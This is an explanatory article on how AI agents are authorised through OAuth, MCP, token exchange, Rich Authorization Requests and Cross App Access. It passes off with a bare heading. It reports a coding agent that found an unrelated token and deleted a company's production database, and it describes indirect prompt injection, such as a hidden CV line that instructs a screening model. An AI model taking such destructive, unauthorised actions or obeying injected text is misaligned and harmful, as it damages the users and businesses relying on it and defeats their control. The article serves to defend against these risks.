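# Authorising AI agents: narrow permissions, delayed human approval and the limits of email and push confirmations

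## How software gets permission to act through an API

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on outside services for a person or an organisation, such as searching mailboxes, updating customer records, booking travel or starting bank transfers. Authorising an agent means deciding which actions it may take, for whom and under what conditions, and making the services it calls enforce those decisions. Engineers designed most of the mechanisms for this before AI agents existed, so that one application could use another with a person's consent. Agents now use the same interfaces and consent screens.

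### Identity and permission

An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Where a person might pay a bill by filling in a form on the bank's website, a program can pay it by sending the bank's API a short message with the payee's account number and the amount. Business systems now connect to each other through APIs, which is why the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treated secure APIs as critical to the security of a whole enterprise when it announced its *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*.

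Before a service acts on an API request, it must establish who or what is making the request (authentication) and decide what that party may do (authorisation). A bank can be certain that a request comes from a customer's bookkeeping program and still refuse it because the customer only allowed the program to read statements. When the program is an AI agent, the service has two identities to establish. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, South (2025) separates authentication of the agent software from authentication of the user, and adds that the service must also capture the user's intention to delegate.

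The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a long random string that the service issues to a customer. The customer's program sends the key with every request, and anyone who has the key can use it. The key usually identifies an account or a program, not the person using the program, and it gives access to everything the account can reach unless the service adds restrictions.

Users once gave an application access to their data by handing over their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, often in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. A user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

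### One pass through OAuth

OAuth is the standard framework by which a user lets an application use an API without giving it her password. It has four roles. The resource owner is usually the user. The client is the application that wants access. The resource server hosts the data and answers API requests. The authorisation server records the user's consent and issues credentials to the client; it may belong to the same company as the resource server. Hardt's own example is a user who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. In the most common form of OAuth, the authorisation-code flow, this takes five steps:

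1. The printing service sends the user's browser to the authorisation server. The request includes the printing service's identifier, the permissions it wants, a return address and a value that must come back unchanged, which helps the service to detect forged replies.
2. The authorisation server establishes who the user is, for instance by password, and typically shows a consent screen with the name of the application and the access it wants. The user agrees or refuses.
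3. If she agrees, the authorisation server sends her browser back to the printing service with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The printing service sends the code directly to the authorisation server, together with proof of its own identity.
5. The authorisation server checks all of this and replies with an access token and, optionally, a refresh token.

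From then on the printing service attaches the access token to each request, and the photo site checks the token before it releases a picture. The printing service never receives the user's password. Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of her browser, where other software might read it.

The permissions in the first step are called scopes. A scope is a short name such as "files:read" or "files:write", and each authorisation server defines its own list. The server may grant less than the client requested, but it must report the difference. Scopes usually cover a whole class of operations. For example, a scope for sending mail typically allows any message to any recipient.

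An access token is a string that represents certain scopes for a certain period. Some tokens contain the permissions in a form that the API can verify, and others point to a record at the authorisation server. Access tokens tend to be short-lived (Hardt's sample token expires after an hour). A refresh token lasts longer, and the client sends it only to the authorisation server, to obtain a new access token with the same scopes or narrower ones. The user need not be present, so an application can keep obtaining working credentials for months after a single click on a consent screen.

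### What a language model adds

The programmers of the printing service decided in advance which API calls it would make, so it fetches an album and then its pictures in the same way every time. An agent is technically a client too, and South describes it as one, adding that the "tools" it uses are often wrappers around existing APIs. But Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that conventional software fixes its sequence of calls in code and keeps that logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent assembles the sequence while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Its plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, and it may find a file it needs, or switch to another tool, only after seeing an intermediate result.

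Users' instructions to agents can also be less precise. South contrasts a button click, which clearly records what the user wanted, with a scanned invoice uploaded with a spoken command, which leaves the agent to work out what the user is asking for and how far its authority extends. OAuth's design suits this kind of client poorly in several ways. One is the common assumption, noted by the Agentic AI Foundation, that interactions between user and application are short.

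Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources and other software. A company offers its tool through an MCP server, and the application containing the agent acts as the MCP client. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, though downloads are a better measure of developers' activity than of the number of agents at work. According to South, the protocol's first design had no authentication. Support for authorisation remains optional in the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), but a protected MCP server acts as an OAuth resource server and the MCP client acts as an OAuth client, following a draft revision called OAuth 2.1.

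An agent takes its instructions from text, so anyone who can supply it with text may be able to direct it. This is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. This is an "indirect" prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system and only wrote a document that it later processed.

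The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why the problem persists. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because a database can enforce a separation between commands and data. A language model, by contrast, only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed, and David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate the vulnerability completely.

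Measured attack success rates vary considerably. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the training methods behind a model family predicted its resistance better than raw capability did. The attackers could see the whole conversation, an advantage they would often lack in practice. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports a higher average, with 19.6% of attack runs classed as compromised by a language model acting as judge and 15.4% by a rule-based check. It tested GPT-4o-mini and other models well behind the current ones, so its average is a poor guide to how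 a new agent would perform. Even the lower rates leave an agent exposed, because someone who can send it one malicious email can usually send two hundred.

Security engineers call a program in such an agent's position a "confused deputy". Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite it, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, and could not indicate which it was relying on for a given write. His remedy was to have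 the user pass along a "capability", an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that the compiler would never use its own authority to carry out a user's request.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. When a model can call APIs, he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to those APIs. OAuth does not stop an attacker who manipulates the model, because the agent is the registered client, the token is genuine and the scope covers the call.

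### Grants and approvals

A person can give an agent permission at two different moments, and Zhou and Zhang have separate terms for them. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent in advance, under stated conditions and within the limits of the organisation's own policy. An approval is an explicit decision by the user, or by a reviewer whom the organisation has named, to allow one sensitive operation or to extend the grant. Sensitive actions are those that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and disclosures to outsiders. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that a client exchanges for an access token. The authorisation code is one of these.)

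Someone who gives a grant does not yet know what the agent will come across. An approval is given once there is a specific proposal to look at, with a recipient and an amount, but the approver may be away from her desk and take hours to answer. Services collect her answer through a confirmation, such as a link in an email or a tap on a phone notification.

Zhou and Zhang illustrate the boundary with an assistant that must prepare a report and send it to a designated partner. A trusted directory lists Alice as the partner's contact, and a document the assistant retrieves contains a request to copy in Bob. Both are relevant to the task, but the directory entry only helps the assistant make a choice that the grant already allows. Copying in Bob would widen the grant, which a retrieved document cannot authorise, so someone with the authority to do so would have to approve the extra disclosure.

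OAuth can widen permissions during a task, but in large units. If an agent with the scope "files:read" tries to change a file on an MCP server, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, "files:write". The client can then request a new token that covers both scopes. A user who consents at that point may have a single edit in mind, but she has extended a grant, in the terms used above, because the new token also allows other edits until it expires.

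### The weekend invoice, an invented example

In this invented example, Mara looks after the accounts of a small company. On Friday she tells an agent to pay supplier invoices that arrive over the weekend, up to 5,000 euros in total. The agent has a separate access token for her mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's API. The bank token includes a scope for making payments, but the 5,000 euro limit appears only in Mara's instruction.

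On Sunday an invoice for 4,800 euros arrives by email from a supplier that the company has paid many times. The bank account number on the invoice is different from the one in the accounting system.

The amount is within Mara's limit, the supplier is familiar and the agent's token is valid for the payment. The supplier may have changed banks, but a thief who had copied an old invoice or broken into the supplier's mailbox could also have sent this one. He would not need to hide instructions in it, because the new account number alone would redirect the money. Mara did not mention changed accounts on Friday. Her instruction covers supplier invoices, and on a plain reading this is one. But the new number could also be treated as the assistant should treat the request to copy in Bob, as the addition of a recipient nobody has approved. The agent could pay, hold the invoice until Monday, or message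 Mara and wait for her answer.

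## Why permissions built for human-driven integrations fit agents badly

If Mara's agent pays the invoice on Sunday, the bank's API will probably accept the payment. A payment to the supplier's usual account would pass exactly the same checks on the token, because the scope covers payments as a class and names no payee. The bank may run fraud checks of its own, but the permission Mara granted gives it no way to distinguish the old account from the new one. (An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can write a payee and an amount into the permission.)

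Writers largely agree on why these permissions fit agents badly, but disagree about the remedy. OAuth suits an application that a person connects and then uses, and agents depart from that pattern in several ways. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that OAuth's design assumes the user is there to consent and that authority passes in one step from one client to one service. They conclude that agents need newly designed identity systems. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care*, an article promoting an access-management product, also criticises treating access as a one-time check, but argues that the existing standards are enough if companies apply them more precisely. South takes a middle position, that current OAuth works well for an agent using several tools inside one company while its user waits, but that problems start when the agent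 works unattended or crosses into another organisation's systems.

### The assumptions behind a consent screen

A consent screen needs someone to read it, which was easy to arrange when people connected applications themselves. A user who had just asked a printing service to fetch her photos was at the keyboard and knew why the request had appeared. Later access also tended to follow a predictable pattern. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 applications that connect to Google accounts and judged that 36 needed data only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram, 7 only at installation, and 19 on a schedule. But an agent may need a new permission at an unpredictable time. Mara's agent comes across the changed account number two days after she gave her instruction, when she may not be near a screen.

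Because the user was present, her clicks were also good evidence of what she wanted. When someone clicks "save" in a drawing program, the program sends a request to her online storage as a direct result. It may have permission to change every file she owns, but as long as it is not malicious and works properly, it changes only the ones she selects. Mara's agent has no such click to act on, so it would have to infer from "pay supplier invoices" that she wants money sent to the new account.

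Conventional software makes a fixed set of calls, so an API provider could review a client in advance and compare its requests with its scopes. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that an agent can discover new tools and other agents while it runs, so nobody can fix the boundary of the system at design time. The agent can also take actions that no list of scopes anticipated, while the contents of its token stay the same after it is issued.

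It may not even be clear whose software the client is. Many MCP servers offer dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself and receive an identifier automatically. Developers then don't have to register every agent with every server by hand, but South warns that the result is a large number of clients with no link to any accountable developer or organisation.

OAuth's printing example has one client and one service, but an agent more often works through a chain. It sends a request to an MCP server, which then acts as a client and makes its own request to a customer database or a code repository. The protocol does not fully standardise how the server should authenticate itself at that second step, and according to South many developers write their own solution. An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard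 that would let every service along such a chain trace the authority back to a person. They add that an agent, once authenticated to an MCP server, implicitly gains access to every tool there, even if it needs only one.

OAuth refresh tokens also let an application keep working after its user logs out, though people tend to assume that logging out ends its access. Li and colleagues report that most providers withdraw an application's access only after six months of disuse, and that a few never do. An abandoned connection to a drawing program mostly sits idle until it lapses, but an agent on a standing task keeps working after its user has left, and this activity keeps the connection alive. Withdrawing access deliberately can be difficult too. Where agents have passed on narrower tokens without going back to the authorisation server, South sees no clear way to make a revocation take effect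 immediately throughout the chain.

### Borrowed tokens and shared keys

Developers still have to make their agents work, and two workarounds are common. The first is to let the agent use the user's own token. This is impersonation, since the service receives the user's credential and treats the agent as the user. It appeals to developers largely because it needs no change to the service.

South notes that services often log an agent's call in a form indistinguishable from the user's own action. This makes the audit log less useful to an organisation investigating a problem. Suppose Mara's agent had borrowed the token from her banking app instead of obtaining its own. The bank's log would show Mara paying 4,800 euros to a new account on Sunday. If the invoice turned out to be fraudulent, an investigator could not tell from that entry whether Mara, her agent or someone who had stolen the token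 had made the payment.

Under delegation, by contrast, the agent acts for the user under its own name. The token identifies both, typically with the user in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field. An authorisation server can issue such a token in exchange for the user's, a procedure known as token exchange. The bank could then record that the agent made the payment on Mara's behalf, which would make it much easier to tell who acted. Delegation would not have stopped the payment, because the token's scope could be just as broad as before.

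The other workaround is a static API key, which the developer creates once and the agent uses until somebody replaces it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that some services people want to connect to a language model don't support OAuth, so many MCP tools take an API key instead. If five agents share one key, a log entry doesn't show which agent made the call or whose task it was working on, and the company can't revoke one agent's access without replacing the key for all five.

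Credential sharing appears to be widespread. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

### Measurements of excess permission

It is hard to find direct measurements of how far agents' permissions exceed what their tasks require. The closest evidence is about ordinary OAuth applications and the credentials MCP servers use.

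Li and colleagues took their 62 applications from Google's Workspace Marketplace, including popular and obscure ones from every category. They installed each application and noted the data it requested, stopping once ten in a row had turned up nothing new. Two of the researchers then independently judged from the applications' descriptions what data each one needed for its functions, and settled their differences by discussion. By their assessment, 50 of the 62 applications (81%) requested more data than they needed. Developers often had no alternative. For example, a service that builds travel itineraries from flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's email because the Gmail API offers no narrower permission that fits.

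The 81% is not an estimate for the whole marketplace, since the authors chose the applications for variety and inferred their needs without seeing the source code. The applications were conventional ones, so the problem of excess permission predates AI agents. A drawing program with access to every file will normally leave most of them untouched, but an agent with the same access may use it, either on its own or because an attacker has manipulated it.

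*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of authentication on MCP servers. The team collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected systems, and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 answered as live servers, and a manual check of 100 of those found one false positive. Of the live servers, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% used a static token or API key and 30.45% used OAuth.

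Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the share without authentication is less alarming than it looks. But a company had meant one of them for internal use, and anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The same team tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one security flaw in each, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account. The 119 servers are not typical, because the team tested only those with dynamic client registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict corporate access controls. The best-defended servers are therefore probably missing. The flaws also concern how easily an attacker could obtain access, not how much access a token gives.

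*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers for Astrix, a company that sells tools for managing software credentials. It found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. The OAuth figure among live servers was higher, at 30.45%, but the gap may reflect the kinds of servers studied rather than an improvement in practice. Published code includes many servers that people run on their own computers, where a key in a configuration file is the easiest arrangement. Neither study measured how much each credential permitted, and a static key can permit less than an OAuth token.

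### Breadth and theft in two incidents

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI coding agent deleted the production database its customers were using. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

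Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, and did not know that it could delete storage. He claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway disputes this. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes four levels of access and says the token had the broadest, which covers everything in a customer's account. He writes that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

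Crane seems to be wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but he has a point that they may not have restricted which operations were allowed. Abdelwahab describes tokens that work only within a workspace or project, but he mentions limits on operations only for the OAuth permissions meant for third-party applications. A token for managing the domains of live services would presumably need access to the live project, so it might also have been able to delete that project's storage. Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

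A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script. That is reasonable when a programmer has decided beforehand what the script should delete, but nobody had decided that the agent should delete this volume. Railway (2026) has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay. Crane at first had to use a three-month-old backup, and his customers had no bookings for some of the people who arrived to collect cars. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both he and Railway later said the data had been restored.

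The agent, not an outside thief, picked up a credential that nobody had given it for the task, so careless storage played a part. But if the token had covered only domains, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

The thefts from Salesloft's Drift in August 2025 had a different cause. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, and customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub environment between March and June, later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the OAuth refresh tokens that customers had issued. They used the tokens to query customers' data from 8 to 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration,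 and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

These accounts show no sign that the chat agent misbehaved or that anyone manipulated its model. Any product holding refresh tokens for so many companies would have been an attractive target. Narrower scopes would not have prevented the break-in, but they could have reduced what the thieves took. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the stolen records, and adds that the thieves were looking for credentials to other cloud services.

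It is less clear how much of this access was excessive. A sales assistant has good reasons to read accounts and sales opportunities, and perhaps fewer to read support cases. The Drift case is therefore stronger evidence against letting one company hold long-lived tokens than against broad scopes. The PocketOS case is a better example of a token that could do far more than its owner wanted.

### Agents that use the website instead

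An agent can also avoid API permissions by operating a web browser while logged in as the user. No authorisation server issues it a token with a limited scope, so it can generally do whatever the user could do on that site. If Mara's agent signed in to the bank's website with her password, even the coarse distinction between reading statements and making payments would no longer apply, unless the bank asked her to confirm the payment. South considers it nearly impossible for a service to tell such an agent's actions from the user's, which makes this another form of impersonation.

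In 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, from making purchases on its site. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, Amazon complains that Meta never asked for access, that Muse does not identify itself as an agent while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads.

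Meta's reply, if accurate, addresses the danger that the model might leak a password, but not what Muse can do once it has logged in. Amazon's terms now require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each web request, which Muse does not send. That would help with honest agents, but any program can leave the text out or copy another agent's.

A proposal called Web Bot Auth would replace such text with a cryptographic signature that a website can verify. A shop could then be sure which company's agent was visiting. The signature would not show whether the customer had asked for the purchase, and the agent would still be using her full account.

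## The case for tightening existing OAuth standards

The provider's own API token used to delete PocketOS's database worked for anyone who found it and gave access to everything in the customer's account. OAuth has extensions that address both faults. One makes a token useless without a matching cryptographic key, and another limits a token to a described operation. People who favour tightening OAuth argue that agents mostly need such extensions applied consistently, and that anyone designing a replacement would have to solve the same problems again.

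*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes this case most fully. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, and its six authors work for companies that include Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity. They complain that many agent projects develop solutions in isolation and reinvent existing mechanisms. South adds that if every vendor builds its own identity system for agents, developers will have to write a separate integration for each one and will face different weaknesses in each.

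Aaron Parecki, who directs work on identity standards at Okta, took the same position in the title of a talk to MCP developers, *Evolution, not Revolution* (2026). Okta sells identity services to companies and gains if they route their agents' access through them. WorkOS, which also sells login and authorisation software, supported South's white paper. Parecki contributed to that paper too, and he co-wrote Kasselman's draft, the IETF draft on Cross App Access and the proposal that brought Cross App Access into MCP. The agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

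The proposed remedy is a strict profile, which turns some of the many choices that OAuth leaves to implementers into requirements. South recommends profiles from IPSIE, an OpenID Foundation working group on company identity systems, and Kasselman and colleagues point to FAPI 2.0, a profile for high-security uses. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in every OAuth server they tested in detail, which gives some support to this idea but also suggests that OAuth has become hard to implement correctly. One of Parecki's own slides reads "Specs are not good tutorials!", and another names more than twenty specifications.

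### Naming the agent and the API

Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another, such as a delegated token that names both user and agent. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the user, and can include an actor token, which identifies the program acting for her. In Mara's case the main fields of the new token might be:

```
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
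  "aud": "bank-payments-api",
  "scope": "payments:write"
}
```

For example, the bank can use this to let Mara pay a new account after a security check but refuse the same request from an agent. If the agent passes work to a second agent, RFC 8693 allows one "act" entry to contain another, so that the token also lists the earlier actors. The earlier entries are for information only, and a service should base its decision on the user and the current actor.

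Engineers have not agreed on where to put an agent's identifier. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", the field for the OAuth client. In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's, although two of them also co-wrote the other draft. This matters when a company runs fifty agents inside one application, because all fifty may share a client identifier.

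The "aud" (audience) field restricts the token to one API. Under the Resource Indicators extension (RFC 8707), the client names the API it will call, the authorisation server writes that name into the token, and every other API should reject the token. Without this restriction, a malicious MCP server that received a token from Mara's agent could try to use it at her bank. A server that needs to call another API should obtain a separate token for it, which is one of the main uses of token exchange.

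### Stolen tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which an API accepts from anyone who presents them. A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular private key. In one method, DPoP (short for "demonstrating proof of possession", RFC 9449), the client generates a pair of keys and uses the private key to sign a short proof when it asks for a token. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The client then signs a fresh proof for each request, and the API checks that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint.

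The other method uses mutual TLS. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the client presents one too, and the authorisation server ties the token to the client's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies and load balancers often end the encrypted connection and start a new one, so the service behind them does not receive the client's certificate. DPoP avoids this problem because the client sends its proof inside the request.

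A token of either kind would have been useless to the coding agent at PocketOS if the private key had been stored separately. It might not have stopped the Drift attackers, who had reached Drift's cloud systems and could have taken a key kept beside the refresh tokens. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in hardware that does not release them, but do not require it. Even with such hardware, an intruder who controls the running system may be able to use it to sign requests, but only while the intruder has access.

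Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen access token, but a refresh token can undo much of that benefit because it can be used to obtain new ones. Companies therefore need a way to tell other systems that access has ended. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one system notify others that a session has ended, an account is disabled or a risk has risen. Kasselman and colleagues require a service that receives such a signal to stop using the affected tokens without undue delay. But they make subscribing optional, and a service that doesn't subscribe will keep accepting a token until it expires. South wants companies to remove an agent's identity as well as its current credentials, using SCIM, the protocol many already use to create and delete employees' accounts.

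Kasselman and colleagues also reject static API keys for agents and forbid giving the language model access to any credential, so that a prompt injection cannot make it reveal one. The surrounding software attaches the token to the model's calls instead, so a manipulated model can still make calls that use the token.

### A permission that names the payment

Mara's existing bank token carries only a plain scope:

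```
"scope": "payments:write"
```

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR, RFC 9396) let a client describe the permission it wants as structured data. If the supplier had kept its usual account, the permission for Sunday's invoice might have been:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "payee": "Familiar Supplier Ltd",
  "account": "NL00EXMP0123456789",
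  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

The standard supplies "authorization_details", "type" and "actions", and the bank would define the rest. A bank that enforced this permission would refuse to send the money to the new account number on the invoice.

The protection depends on who fills in the account details and when. Mara could not have described the invoice on Friday, because it had not arrived. She could have listed her suppliers' known accounts and set a total of 5,000 euros for the weekend, but the bank would have to keep a running total, since two payments of 3,000 euros would each be under the limit. If the agent asks for a token on Sunday, it supplies the details itself. An agent that had accepted the invoice would ask for permission to pay the new account, but the request would at least include the account number, so Mara or a rule at the authorisation server could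 compare it with the one on file.

RAR also needs work from the API's owner. The authorisation server has to understand each type of permission, describe it to the user in words they can follow and write the granted version into the token. The API has to check every request against that version. The travel service that had to request access to a user's whole Gmail mailbox could not have narrowed that access by sending a RAR object that Google's servers did not support.

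Figures on how many APIs enforce RAR are hard to find, and the available signs are not encouraging. Parecki and colleagues make it an optional addition to Cross App Access, and their worked example covers reading chat messages, not spending money. The MCP authorisation specification does not list RAR among its underlying standards. The format exists, but an agent's developer can use it only with services that have adopted it.

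Another mechanism, the transaction token, protects the details of a request after it arrives. A large service often passes one request among many internal programs, and Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and reuses it with a larger amount. They propose exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one transaction with fixed details. This would stop someone inside the bank's systems from altering Mara's payment, but it would not correct the account if the agent had asked for the wrong one.

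### The MCP rules of July 2026

MCP best shows how much of this programme has become a requirement for agents. Its revision of 28 July 2026 was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026). Support for authorisation is optional. When a server reached over the web does support it, Model Context Protocol says only that the server "should" follow the authorisation specification, which in standards language allows exceptions for good reasons. A server running on the user's own computer should not follow the specification and instead takes its credentials from the local environment, which can mean a static key.

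The rules for those who do adopt it are fairly strict. The client must name the MCP server in every authorisation or token request, and the server must reject any token meant for another service. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another API must not forward the token it received from the client. The client must also use PKCE, in which it creates a one-time secret at the start so that someone who intercepts the authorisation code cannot exchange it for a token. If the authorisation server does not advertise support for PKCE, the client must stop. WorkOS comments that the first two requirements, naming the server and rejecting tokens meant for other services, are not new but are still widely omitted.

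The July revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, which South had criticised for producing clients with no accountable owner. The preferred replacement is a Client ID Metadata Document, a description of the client that its developer publishes at a web address. That address becomes the client's identifier, so an authorisation server can at least see who controls the domain. This is weaker for programs on a user's own computer, because a malicious program there can present another client's address as its own, and the document alone cannot prevent this.

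The rules on scopes are meant to keep the first request small. When the server refuses an unauthorised request, the client should ask for the scopes named in the refusal. If none are named, it should ask for every scope on the server's published list of supported scopes. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the server's operator writes it, and if the operator lists every scope, clients that follow the rule will request them all.

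When an agent later needs more permissions, such as "files:write" in the earlier example, the client requests a new token that combines its old scopes with the new ones, which the specification calls "step-up authorisation". WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that did not combine them. The client had permission to read employee records and requested permission to edit them, but the new token allowed only editing. The next read failed, so the client requested permission to read again and lost permission to edit, and the cycle repeated without end.

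Combining scopes fixes that loop, but permissions then tend to accumulate during a task, and the specification has no step for giving up a scope once the operation is over. This weakens an otherwise promising feature that lets a server decide which scopes a call needs by looking at its contents. Mara's bank could demand an extra scope, say "payments:new-payee", whenever an account is not on file, and the agent would have to stop on Sunday to obtain it. But once Mara had agreed to that scope for one supplier, the agent could use it to pay any new account until the token expired, and the client would ask for it again whenever it requested additional scopes.

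Not every client supports step-up consent. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a client that displayed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to extend the permission during the session. The user had to log out and consent again.

The specification's list of standards does not include RAR, DPoP or token exchange. A bank's MCP server could therefore comply fully with the specification and still accept a bearer token with the scope "payments:write" for a transfer to a thief.

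### Cross App Access, step by step

Employees who use ten tools through an agent may have to complete ten consent screens. In a post of July 2026, Parecki wrote that static keys and repeated OAuth flows look fine in a demonstration but break down at scale. His alternative, Cross App Access, uses the identity provider through which a company's staff already sign in to their applications. Suppose that Mara's agent needs the accounting system, and that both the agent's application and the accounting system accept logins from the company's identity provider. Parecki and colleagues describe four steps:

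1. Mara signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider. The application receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends the assertion back to the identity provider in a token exchange and names the accounting system and the scopes it wants. The identity provider checks the company's policy and may cut the list down. If it agrees, it returns a signed document called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
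3. The application presents the ID-JAG to the accounting system's own authorisation server and proves its identity. That server checks who signed the document, whether it is the intended recipient and whether the document names the same client. It then applies its own rules and issues an access token.
4. The application calls the accounting system's API with the token.

The accounting system keeps control of its own tokens and can refuse a request that the identity provider has allowed. The company can see and stop its agents' connections in one place. Ordinary OAuth does not provide this because the two applications connect directly, and the connection is not visible to the identity provider.

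Cross App Access might also have reduced the damage in the Drift thefts. Under this scheme, the accounting system should not issue a refresh token, so the application needs a valid ID-JAG to get a new access token when the old one expires. A vendor in Drift's position would not need to hold a long-lived Salesforce token for every customer. It might still hold refresh tokens from its customers' identity providers, but a thief would have to impersonate the vendor to use them, and each customer could cut off the vendor's access centrally. However, access might not end immediately. In the draft's examples, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours, so unless the service also received a revocation signal, an agent could keep working for most of a day after an administrator withdrew its permission.

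The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted the scheme as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which Carleton (2026) declared stable in June in an announcement of the same name. The announcement lists clients including Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and seven server suppliers, including Asana, Figma and Atlassian, though Atlassian described its own version as a private beta. The scheme delivers its benefits only if the identity provider, the client and the server all support it, and Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch.

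Cross App Access would also not help with the payment itself. It works only where the service already trusts the company's identity provider to sign its users in. An accounting system sold to businesses may well do so, but Mara's bank probably runs its own login. The draft also doesn't guarantee that the accounting system will learn which agent is acting. It allows an application to send an actor token, but leaves later documents to define how to check the token and whether the ID-JAG should contain an "act" field.

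### Whose consent counts

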